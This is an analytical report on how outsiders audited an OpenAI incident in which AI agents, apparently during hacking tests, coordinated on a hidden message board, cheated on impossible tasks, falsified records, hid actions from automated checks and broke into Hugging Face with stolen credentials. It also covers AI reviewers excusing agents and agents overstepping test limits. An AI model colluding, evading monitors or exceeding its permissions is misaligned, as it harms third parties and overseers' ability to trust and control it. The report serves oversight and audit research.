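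The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, the larger set showed them that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra estimate that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

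The outside investigators also discovered only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public would have received a report by credible outsiders that lacked both findings.

### How complete the records were

With the new set, the investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search every transcript for the writer of each. In 93 cases, it found the exact action that produced the message. The investigators believe it also identified the agent behind six more, without finding the action. Their published breakdown adds to 101, so one of the smaller categories appears to be off by one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board.

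One failure in a sample of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share as low as about 95%. "Over 95%" is therefore a fair reading of the test, but "well over" depends partly on the investigators' judgement. The result was still much better than the second visit's.

Some transcripts ended while the agent was apparently still posting, so a transcript was not always a complete record. In one case, a small program that the agent had left running posted a message about three and a half hours after the transcript ended.

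Other gaps came from resets, which returned the agent's working environment to an earlier state. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory, but left its messages on the board. Two of the 100 messages came from such a lost period. The same agent had sent both, and it later remarked in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Taking these gaps into account, the investigators estimated that the transcripts captured "a bit over 90%" of board activity.

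They could make this estimate because they had two separate records, the transcripts and the board, and could look for each message in both. Like comparing transcripts with a gateway's log, this method can't reveal activity that left no trace in either record. OpenAI had found the new transcripts by searching for use of the board, so an agent that took part in the attack without using the board would appear only if the earlier selection had included it.

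Agents also communicated outside the main message board. They had set up an earlier board in another part of the same service about five hours before the main one. Some exchanged files through outside websites or Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the service. The investigators found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. They searched the transcripts themselves and judged that channels outside the service carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

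The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had materially altered the board, though they thought it unlikely. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. With those rights, an agent could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do so during the period they studied, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

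The investigators looked for falsified tool records beyond the small tests in about 7% of the transcripts and found none, but acknowledged that a sufficiently successful attempt might leave no sign. They relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed nothing that contradicted it, but could not prove it without access to the original storage.

### Putting the events in order

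The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. This was a serious problem for an inquiry into coordination, which requires knowing the order of events.

The investigators estimated when each step happened from the few points in the transcript where the time was known. Agents sometimes learned the real time during their work, for example by checking the computer's date or receiving a web page that included one. The investigators spaced the steps between these points evenly. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 50 and 10:20 at step 90, they would date step 70 to 10:10.

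To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The times the agents had seen were correct to within a few seconds, and the estimates in between to within a few minutes.

Those figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most of the tests were therefore close to another known time. Where known times were sparse, and near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate could be off by hours. The worst error in the tests was about nine hours. The investigators could therefore trace the attack from day to day with some confidence, but were less sure which of two agents had made a discovery first.

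### The seven answers

The investigators called their answers preliminary. The evidence for them varied in strength.

| Question | Answer | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they meant for release? | The research model in about 95% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 5% | OpenAI's word that it never intended to release the research model |
| What were the agents' instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks, using only the specified weakness | Agents may also have treated other agents' messages as instructions |
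| What was the sequence of events? | Message board on 8 July, joint projects to cheat from 9 July, attack from 11 July | Approximate times |
| What was their reasoning? | They knew that the attack was outside their task, and joined mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and to help other agents | Stated reasons that nobody could test on the main model |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | The searches could have missed rare or subtle cases |
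| Did they collaborate? | Extensively, with coordinators, assignments and vetoes | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | The investigators couldn't rerun the main model on a corrected test |

The finding on collaboration is the best supported, since thousands of messages on the board match actions in the transcripts. The finding that agents hardly ever tried to hide from people is weaker, because it depends on an AI system having noticed every relevant passage in an immense body of text.

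Across all the transcripts, the searches found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none of those agents did so. The searches may have missed cases here too, but they would probably have found many more if such warnings had been common.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI also controlled the draft at one stage, because the investigators had written part of it on the company's premises and had to wait for OpenAI to send it to their own accounts. The investigators submitted a first version on 1 August, followed by five revised ones. OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits on 24 August, before publication on 26 August.

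Companies have security reasons to keep material on their own premises. METR disclosed on 31 August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but a developer might still hesitate to send METR a thousand transcripts from an unreleased model.

The most visible restriction was on publishing the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty, and they paraphrased others. They marked every paraphrase and put the parts they were unsure of in separate brackets. They left out one passage because they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase. Readers can therefore tell quotations from paraphrases,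 but they can't check the paraphrases against the original text.

The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what agents did after finding the board. They believe this is too high, and give 3–4% as their best estimate. OpenAI also redacted the method for estimating how long the resets lasted and the reasons for the correction, so readers cannot check the lower figure. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used as well.

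The investigators placed a redaction summary statement on the first page to help readers judge the effect of these cuts. They wrote that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is useful because METR has shown that it is willing to report the opposite, as it did after assessing Anthropic later in the year.

The terms were also better than some that METR had accepted before. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether criminals could misuse gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI "for review and approval". In 2026, OpenAI could remove facts, but the investigators could tell readers whether the missing facts mattered.

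Apart from formal redactions, OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra were also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators were honest to disclose the pressure on their judgement calls, and few auditors would do so. But they don't identify those calls, so outsiders can't tell whether they softened an adjective or dropped a criticism. METR would have faced this pressure even if OpenAI had redacted nothing, because it depends on companies letting it in again.

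### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the outside investigators' report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the investigators' 91-page one. OpenAI's report was broader, covering the months before the attack, the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and plans. Nearly all of this was outside the investigators' mandate.

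In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and the staff took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt version. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't realise at the time what the message board meant, and concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

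OpenAI also looked for causes in the model's training. It searched old chains of thought and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one of them. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. METR wanted independent researchers to be able to make or check findings of this kind, but in this case only OpenAI had the training records.

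OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI's report doesn't identify which findings CrowdStrike validated. The outside investigators didn't see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm anything in it. Claims about the remedies therefore depend on OpenAI alone. For example, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

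Hugging Face, however, had its own records of the attack. Outside records like these exist only because the agents attacked another company. OpenAI realised that its agents might be responsible partly because it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation also found the address of OpenAI's software service. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

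The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, within hours of finding one another, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because the scoring system might detect that they had obtained the answers improperly. If that is right, storing the answers more securely wouldn't have removed the motive. The investigators based their explanation on what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other, and it is the best example of what outsiders added through access to the raw reasoning.

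The reports also seem to conflict over the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. The investigators found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from those transcripts, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the same cases. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, although it had read the investigators' drafts. Anyone who relies on such transcripts in future will need to know which explanation is correct.

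Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and didn't respond to her question about this. The investigators provide some of the missing information in their answer on instructions, where they describe the rule that agents had to use the specified weakness.

### Who set the terms

Early coverage concentrated on the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believed better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Critics of the investigation were more concerned that OpenAI, its subject, had chosen the dates, agreed the list of questions, supplied the records and edited the result. They said nobody in other industries would call such an inquiry independent. Some wanted a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate air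 accidents and publishes its own conclusions.

Much of this criticism is factually correct, and the investigators disclosed most of the relevant facts themselves. The choice of dates limited the investigation most. Agents had learned to use message boards during training in May, so investigators studying a period that began on 26 June could see how the agents organised an attack but not how they had acquired the habit of using the boards. One critic argued that the investigators should have insisted on a longer period or publicly withdrawn. Withdrawing would have put pressure on OpenAI, but if OpenAI had then gone ahead alone, the public would have had only the company's account, which explained the motive differently.

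The evidence gives less support to the stronger accusation that the investigation was a cover-up. OpenAI confirmed that its first selection of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity and supplied a thousand more, which a company trying to hide the scale of the incident would have had little reason to do. It also disclosed warnings it had missed, which the investigators weren't entitled to look for. Several of the redactions suggest that OpenAI may still have used its control to protect information about the research model.

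METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly during a busy period and for bringing in outsiders during the company's own inquiry. This praise has some basis, since the early start let the investigators ask for better records while OpenAI was still collecting them.

The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation at every stage, though, which limits its value as a precedent. No rule required the company to invite the investigators back after 31 July or to replace its first selection of transcripts. If it had declined, the investigators could have warned readers that their evidence was incomplete, but could not have told them what was in the missing transcripts.

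## Reading more records than people can read

The investigators at OpenAI could not have read every transcript even if the company had provided them all on the first day. Many ran to millions of tokens. Four tokens make about three English words, so a transcript of five million tokens contains about 3.75 million words and would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 160 years of full-time work.

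An inspector with full access therefore has to read a sample, have AI models read for her, or do both. Most of what agents do is routine, so she may read for weeks without finding the kind of event she is looking for. The event may also be spread over several transcripts. If she draws 1% of a month's transcripts at random, she has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing the coder's, which looks harmless alone, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing both the coder's and the tester's. If she instead draws 1% of jobs and reads every transcript from each, she has a 1 in 100 chance of seeing the whole episode, for about the same amount of reading. She can do this only if the company's records show which transcripts belong to the same job.

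### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of all transcripts contains a certain event, such as an agent deleting a test it should have kept. A randomly drawn transcript lacks the event with probability 1 − p, and n of them all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the inspector reads n transcripts and finds no event, her 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

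(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 transcripts and 0.23% for 1,300.

Even at the lower figure of 0.23%, if a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month, 2,300 of them could contain bad behaviour. An event that occurs in ten of the million has only a 1.3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,300. To lower the bound to ten in a million, the inspector would need to read more than 250,000 transcripts and find no bad behaviour in any of them.

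Readers also miss some events, and if a reader catches only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(d × n). For a reader who catches 70% of events and finds none in a sample of 1,300 records, the bound is 0.33%.

Vadlamani and colleagues recommend treating audits as statistical problems of this kind, but warn that automatic filtering of the records adds its own errors. The formula assumes random selection, independent transcripts and complete records, and any of these assumptions can fail.

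A keyword search breaks the assumption of random selection. OpenAI chose most of the 1,300 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, which was a good way to learn what happened there. But even if a perfect reader had found that none of those agents broke some other rule, that would not have limited how often the tens of thousands of other agents could have broken it. An inspector who uses a keyword search should therefore also read a random sample of the transcripts that did not match.

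Copying between agents can invalidate the inspector's bound if she draws transcripts in batches. If she draws each transcript separately from a full list for September, her bound for that month holds even if the agents copied one another, because it applies to a fixed set of records. But suppose her 1,300 transcripts come from 13 groups of 100 agents, and the agents in each group always behave alike. Her sample then counts as only 13 independent transcripts, and her bound is about 21%. If the copying is weaker, she can roughly correct for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,300 transcripts count as about 119, and the bound is 2.5%. In *BLADE*, a study of failed agent runs, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) handle a similar problem by keeping all the runs of one task together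 when they calculate margins of error.

Copying also makes it risky to apply a bound from September's records to October. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. A random sample from 7 July could have put a low bound on behaviour that hundreds of agents had adopted by 11 July.

Missing records can matter more than the size of the sample. If a company has transcripts for 99% of its agents' runs, the other 1% could all contain the event. An inspector who finds no events in a sample of 1,300 transcripts then can't rule out an overall rate as high as about 1.2%, and reading another 10,000 would barely lower that limit. She should try to recover the missing records before reading more of the others.

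### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Most tests of how well AI models read such records use failure attribution. A model receives the record of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs with answers that experts agreed on. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

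Scores have since risen considerably. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the information each step used. It then works forwards, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one of them corrected it. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves. From both searches it picks up to four candidates and has a model judge whether repairing each would have prevented the failure. EMFA doesn't rerun anything to test these judgments.

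Guo and colleagues' method, also called BLADE, focuses on the points where one step uses information from another. At each point, a model judges whether the receiving agent used its source properly, for example whether it treated an unverified claim as fact. In the coding job, the model would check how the tester read the coder's note. The model then reads the whole record along with these findings and chooses a step, possibly one the findings didn't mention.

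Most runs in Who&When are short, averaging 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original error. The paper's method, RCTA, summarises the record in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction.

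| Method | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 58 from Who&When's hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | 126 from Who&When's automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | The same 58 | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | The same 126 | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | 811 with deliberately planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| RCTA (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,140 long runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |
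| RCTA with GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 of the long runs | 64.5% | 30.0% |

Some of the recent gains are small. On the 58 runs, EMFA beat the previous best step score by two runs. On the 126, the model behind BLADE scored 50.0% when it read the whole record at once, so BLADE's extra checks added four points. RCTA's 51.1% on the long runs is less impressive because always guessing the role most often at fault in each source of tasks would be right 40.3% of the time.

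BLADE's most useful result for an inspector is that, on three test sets, it did at least as well when it checked only the most relevant 13–23% of the handoffs between steps as when it checked them all. Reading all 1,228 runs in the study cost an estimated $1.90. Long records need this kind of selection anyway, because some are too long for a model to take in at once. *SAFARI* therefore gives the reviewing model tools to search a record piece by piece.

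People also disagree about these answers. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same long run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have more than one defensible cause, and that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one. In the missing filter example, the coder's removal of the filter is the decisive step because it came earliest, but the integrator would not have merged the code if the tester had kept its test. This explains part of the low scores, but probably not all, because even the best method agreed with the reference step less often than two people agreed with each other.

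An inspector usually has a harder task, because these methods all started from runs known to have failed. The coding job ended with passing tests and a report of success, so someone reading its transcripts would first have to notice that something was wrong.

### How AI reviewers go wrong

AI reviewers did most of the reading in the OpenAI investigation, and some made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

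Their summaries could also be too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reviewer's summary did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reviewer look at the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Greenblatt reports that the reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

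Systematic errors are worse than random ones. A reviewer that overlooks 30% of events at random will probably still catch some in a large sample. But if it excuses a certain kind of deception whenever the agent gives a plausible reason, it may miss every case, and rereading the transcripts with the same model may not help.

Since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation, it might be persuaded by the same excuses as the agents it was judging, or even cover for them. The investigators saw no case in which it lied about what it had read, but weren't confident they would have noticed. The repository case doesn't show that it favoured related models, because an unrelated model might have been just as lenient. To settle this, researchers would need to give the same transcripts to models from several developers and compare their judgements with those of careful human readers.

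Better prompts reduced some of the errors. Greenblatt and his colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but they say the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI reviewers.

### Testing the reviewers

An inspector can measure how many faults a reviewer misses by planting transcripts with a known fault among the real ones. If the reviewer finds 70 out of 100 planted transcripts, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 60% and 79%. At a 60% catch rate, if the reviewer found no such faults in 1,300 real transcripts, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.38%.

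Planting errors allows much larger tests. The human-labelled sets whose sizes *CatchBench* (2026) reports contain between 148 and 204 runs. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, has 12,326 because its developers replayed the start of successful runs and then inserted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure.

However, planted errors can be much easier to spot than real ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. On two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, it found the planted step in 95–100% of runs. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning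 after the error. Guo and colleagues found that a field in the record revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed the field before their tests.

On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted failures but only 20.0% of the natural ones. If a reviewer's catch rate fell that far on real events, the bound from 1,300 clean transcripts would be about 1.2%, not the 0.35% calculated from the planted cases. Different kinds of task may explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 found slightly more of the natural failures (54.5%) than of the planted ones (48.1%), so planted cases can also understate a reviewer's catch rate.

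Test cases should therefore resemble faults from real incidents, including some that are visible only when several transcripts are read together. For the coding job, an inspector could plant a false note in one transcript and the resulting deletion in another. She should also check that a simple classifier can't pick out the planted transcripts. These studies used benchmarks, so they don't show how well planting faults would work in a company's live records.

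Adding a reviewer from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two reviewers that each catch 70% of events would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but only 70% if they missed the same ones. In Xu and Gao's tests, GPT-4.1 and the word-based classifier were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same, so at least one was right on 128. That is encouraging, although someone would still have to decide which to believe when they disagreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends combining the views of different models. Its evidence concerns finding the causes of failures and doesn't establish whether a model judges similar models more leniently.

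Reviewers should reach their conclusions separately. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents in a system vote on which part of it caused a failure, and in one version of the experiment the voters follow one another to the same answer. Unanimous agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is right. A company may refuse to send an unreleased model's transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run another developer's openly available model on its own machines to review them.

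People can find common faults in the AI reviewers' work by checking a random sample of it against the original transcripts. If a reviewer softens one summary in ten, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one softened summary. The investigators at OpenAI checked some of their reviewers' work, but found it hard because short extracts made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

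Human checks are much less effective at finding the automated review's rare misses. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. Suppose someone read 300 randomly chosen transcripts from those the automated review had dismissed and found nothing serious. The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious cases among the dismissed transcripts would still be 1%, or about 1,000 a week.

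## Inspecting material that a company will not release

Careful sampling and reliable AI reviewers do not help inspectors examine material that a company refuses to hand over. Companies commonly withhold weights, training data, code and raw chains of thought. They argue that this material is valuable to competitors or dangerous if misused, that every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, and that access is harder to secure for outsiders than for employees. They conclude that outsiders should have as little access as possible.

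### How sensitive each kind of material is

Losing model weights is dangerous, but other materials carry different risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, compare these risks in an Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is a kind of access an outside evaluator might have, and each column is something that could go wrong. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

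| Access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Querying the model | Getting around its safeguards |
| Reading its internals, including weights | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing its internals | Tampering, removal of safeguards, use for real-world harm, access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Configuration, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | A rival learning how to build a similar model, accidental exposure |
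| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections to other systems | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords or keys, access that outlasts the evaluation |

Permission to change the model has more high ratings than any other permission, because someone with it could plant a hidden trigger that affects every later user. An inspector who wants to know what agents did last month does not need this permission.

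The matrix has no row for agent logs. It groups raw chains of thought with the model's outputs, for which the theft risk is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on many of another model's answers. Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as medium. The thirty excerpts that OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publish would probably not help much with distillation, but a thousand full transcripts might. Even a short passage could reveal something about how the company trained the model.

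The ratings describe how much an attacker would gain from each kind of access, not how likely an assessor is to leak anything. They are based on research, public incidents, and workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative" and acknowledge some threats are hypothetical. Google, which would have to grant such access to its own models, supported the project.

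### How much risk another reader adds

If every reader has the same small chance of leaking something, the expected number of leaks is proportional to the number of readers. When 300 employees can already read a set of transcripts, adding three assessors raises the risk by 1%, or by 10% if each assessor is ten times as likely to leak as an employee. When only five people can copy the weights, adding three assessors raises the risk by 60%, even if they are just as careful. Companies are right that each reader adds risk, but the increase is small for records that many employees can already read.

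Most of the leaks that Hurel and colleagues describe didn't involve assessors. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the data centres where Google trains its models. A contractor left a folder open online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. The closest case to an outside assessment is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Meta had handed out the model without restricting access to it, so the case is a good argument against giving assessors copies, but a much weaker one against letting them read material that stays with the company.

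### Whether outsiders are harder to secure

A company doesn't control an assessor's computers or choose her colleagues. METR, which has had two security incidents, published a description in February 2026 of how it protects confidential information, but a developer still has to take much of that protection on trust. Charnock and colleagues add that assessors who work for several developers could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. Employees who change jobs can do this too, but an assessor may visit two competitors in the same month.

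Most of the other dangers come from remote access, and a company can reduce them by having the assessor work on site. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use routinely, including document rooms, escorts, personnel screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. An assessor who works in a document room on a company computer may well be easier to secure than an employee who works from home, because she has no copy of the material to lose and no password that works from outside.

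An inspector who works on site can still remember what she read after she leaves, and the arrangement takes staff time. The company can also see which files she opens and could guess from them what she suspects. To prevent this, the security team could log her sessions but keep the logs from the team under inspection until she has finished.

### When a test reaches the real world

An assessment can also do harm without leaking anything. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside partners that were testing its models' hacking abilities.

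The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a test on 25 July in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI switched off the filters that block hacking requests and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what uses were allowed. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that the other developer's agent had left publicly visible, and registered accounts with outside online services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on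 3 August.

At Irregular, a security testing company, the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. The target's made-up name happened to match that of a real website. The model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found and used credentials for running the site.

These incidents show that an outside test of a powerful model can harm uninvolved people. But the danger came from running models with their safeguards lowered. Keeping outsiders away would not have removed it, because the Hugging Face attack began the same way during a test that OpenAI ran itself. An assessor who only reads old transcripts doesn't create this risk, so a company should decide separately who may read records and who may run models. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of a test, isolates the environment,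 handles credentials and decides when to stop.

### From risk to minimal access

The case for minimal access is based on the harm a leak could do, but it omits the harm from a fault that nobody outside the company could find. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask only for what their evaluation requires and that developers provide enough for it. This rule is better because it matches access to the question being evaluated. An assessor checking September's permissions doesn't need the model's weights, and even an assessor who has to examine them doesn't need to own a copy.

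Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the security risks. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite assessors when the law doesn't require it. This second argument is weak because companies that volunteer choose how much access to give. Their invitations show that they value some assessment, but not that they would gain from a deeper one.

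### Looking without taking

When a company won't release material, an assessor can use several substitutes, each of which requires her to trust something different. The strongest is usually to read the originals on the company's premises without copying them. She still has to trust that the files are genuine and that the company has shown her all the relevant ones.

An assessor's own colleagues may also have to trust her account. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. Anthropic gave the staff member substantial access, and the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic received the full 26-page report. Only some METR staff received a copy, and it was redacted. Sending two assessors would at least let each check the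 other's reading.

If the company won't let an assessor read the records, she can write a query for its staff to run. She must trust them to run it as written on all the data and return everything it finds. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar with the storage area that held the agents' message board. They had their own copy of the 1.2 million entries that began the way agents' messages did, but not of the other 18.8 million. They examined those with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they didn't look like deliberate messages. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra report that most of those entries did seem related to cheating on hacking tasks.

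An assessor can test such results by asking for something she already knows. In the coding job, she might ask for every test that agents deleted in September. She has already seen the tester's deletion in its transcript, so if the answer omits it, the query missed something or somebody edited the result.

A secure enclave avoids some of this dependence on staff. It is a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program on data the machine's operator can't read, and it can sign a statement of which program it ran. The company supplies the weights, the assessor supplies her tests, and only the results leave the enclave. She has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and she needs other evidence that the company supplied the right weights. An enclave protects against tampering better than a query on the company's ordinary machines, but it is harder to use. Charnock and colleagues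 say that such tools probably need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

### Confirming which model the agents use

Suppose an assessor has tested a model on the company's premises and found no tendency to remove safeguards. The company says the same model ran the coder and the other three agents in September. The assessor wants to confirm this without taking the weights off the premises.

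The company could publish a hash of the weights file, a simple form of commitment that fixes the data without revealing it. If the company later produces a file with the same hash, the inspector knows it is the same file. But the hash doesn't show what the file contains, whether it is the model she tested, or whether any agent ever used it. A company could publish the hash of a well-behaved model and run its agents on another.

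She can close these gaps one at a time:

| Step | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the hash | The company can't later substitute another file | Which model the file contains and who uses it |
| She watches staff compute the hash with her own program and load the same file for her tests | The model she tested is the one in the file | Whether the agents use it |
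| The software that runs the model for the agents logs the hash of the file it loads | The company's records name the right file | Whether the software loaded one file and logged another |
| She picks agents' logged calls at random and reruns them on the file | Most logged calls came from the model she tested | Calls that nobody logged |
| The company also commits to the agents' instructions, tools and permissions | She can compare these with the ones in her tests | How the agents behave in situations she didn't test |

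To rerun a call, an auditor needs its exact input and settings, and something to compare the result with. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to models, the provider records the model's scores for the possible next words at each step. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the answer, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor sends queries like any other customer and reveals who she is only after receiving the answers, so the provider can't switch to the right model just for her.

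An internal assessor could instead rerun a selection of the agents' past calls, provided the company had committed to the scores when the calls were made. If she reran 300 random calls and all the scores matched, she could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of logged calls came from a different model. The scores take up about one kilobyte per token, or up to five gigabytes for a transcript of five million tokens.

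The comparison of scores needs some tolerance, because different chips can produce slightly different scores from the same weights. A slightly altered model might therefore pass. The company may also run a compressed version of the model, which has a different file hash even if it behaves almost identically. The inspector and the company must agree in advance on which file to hash and how close the scores have to be.

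If an inspector can't rerun calls herself, the company could give her a zero-knowledge proof that a particular answer came from the committed weights. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies these proofs to models that score other models' answers, ties the proof to the committed weights with two checks. One confirms that a value belongs to those weights, and the other confirms that the calculation used that same value. Without both checks, a provider could run one model and attach the proof to another model's commitment.

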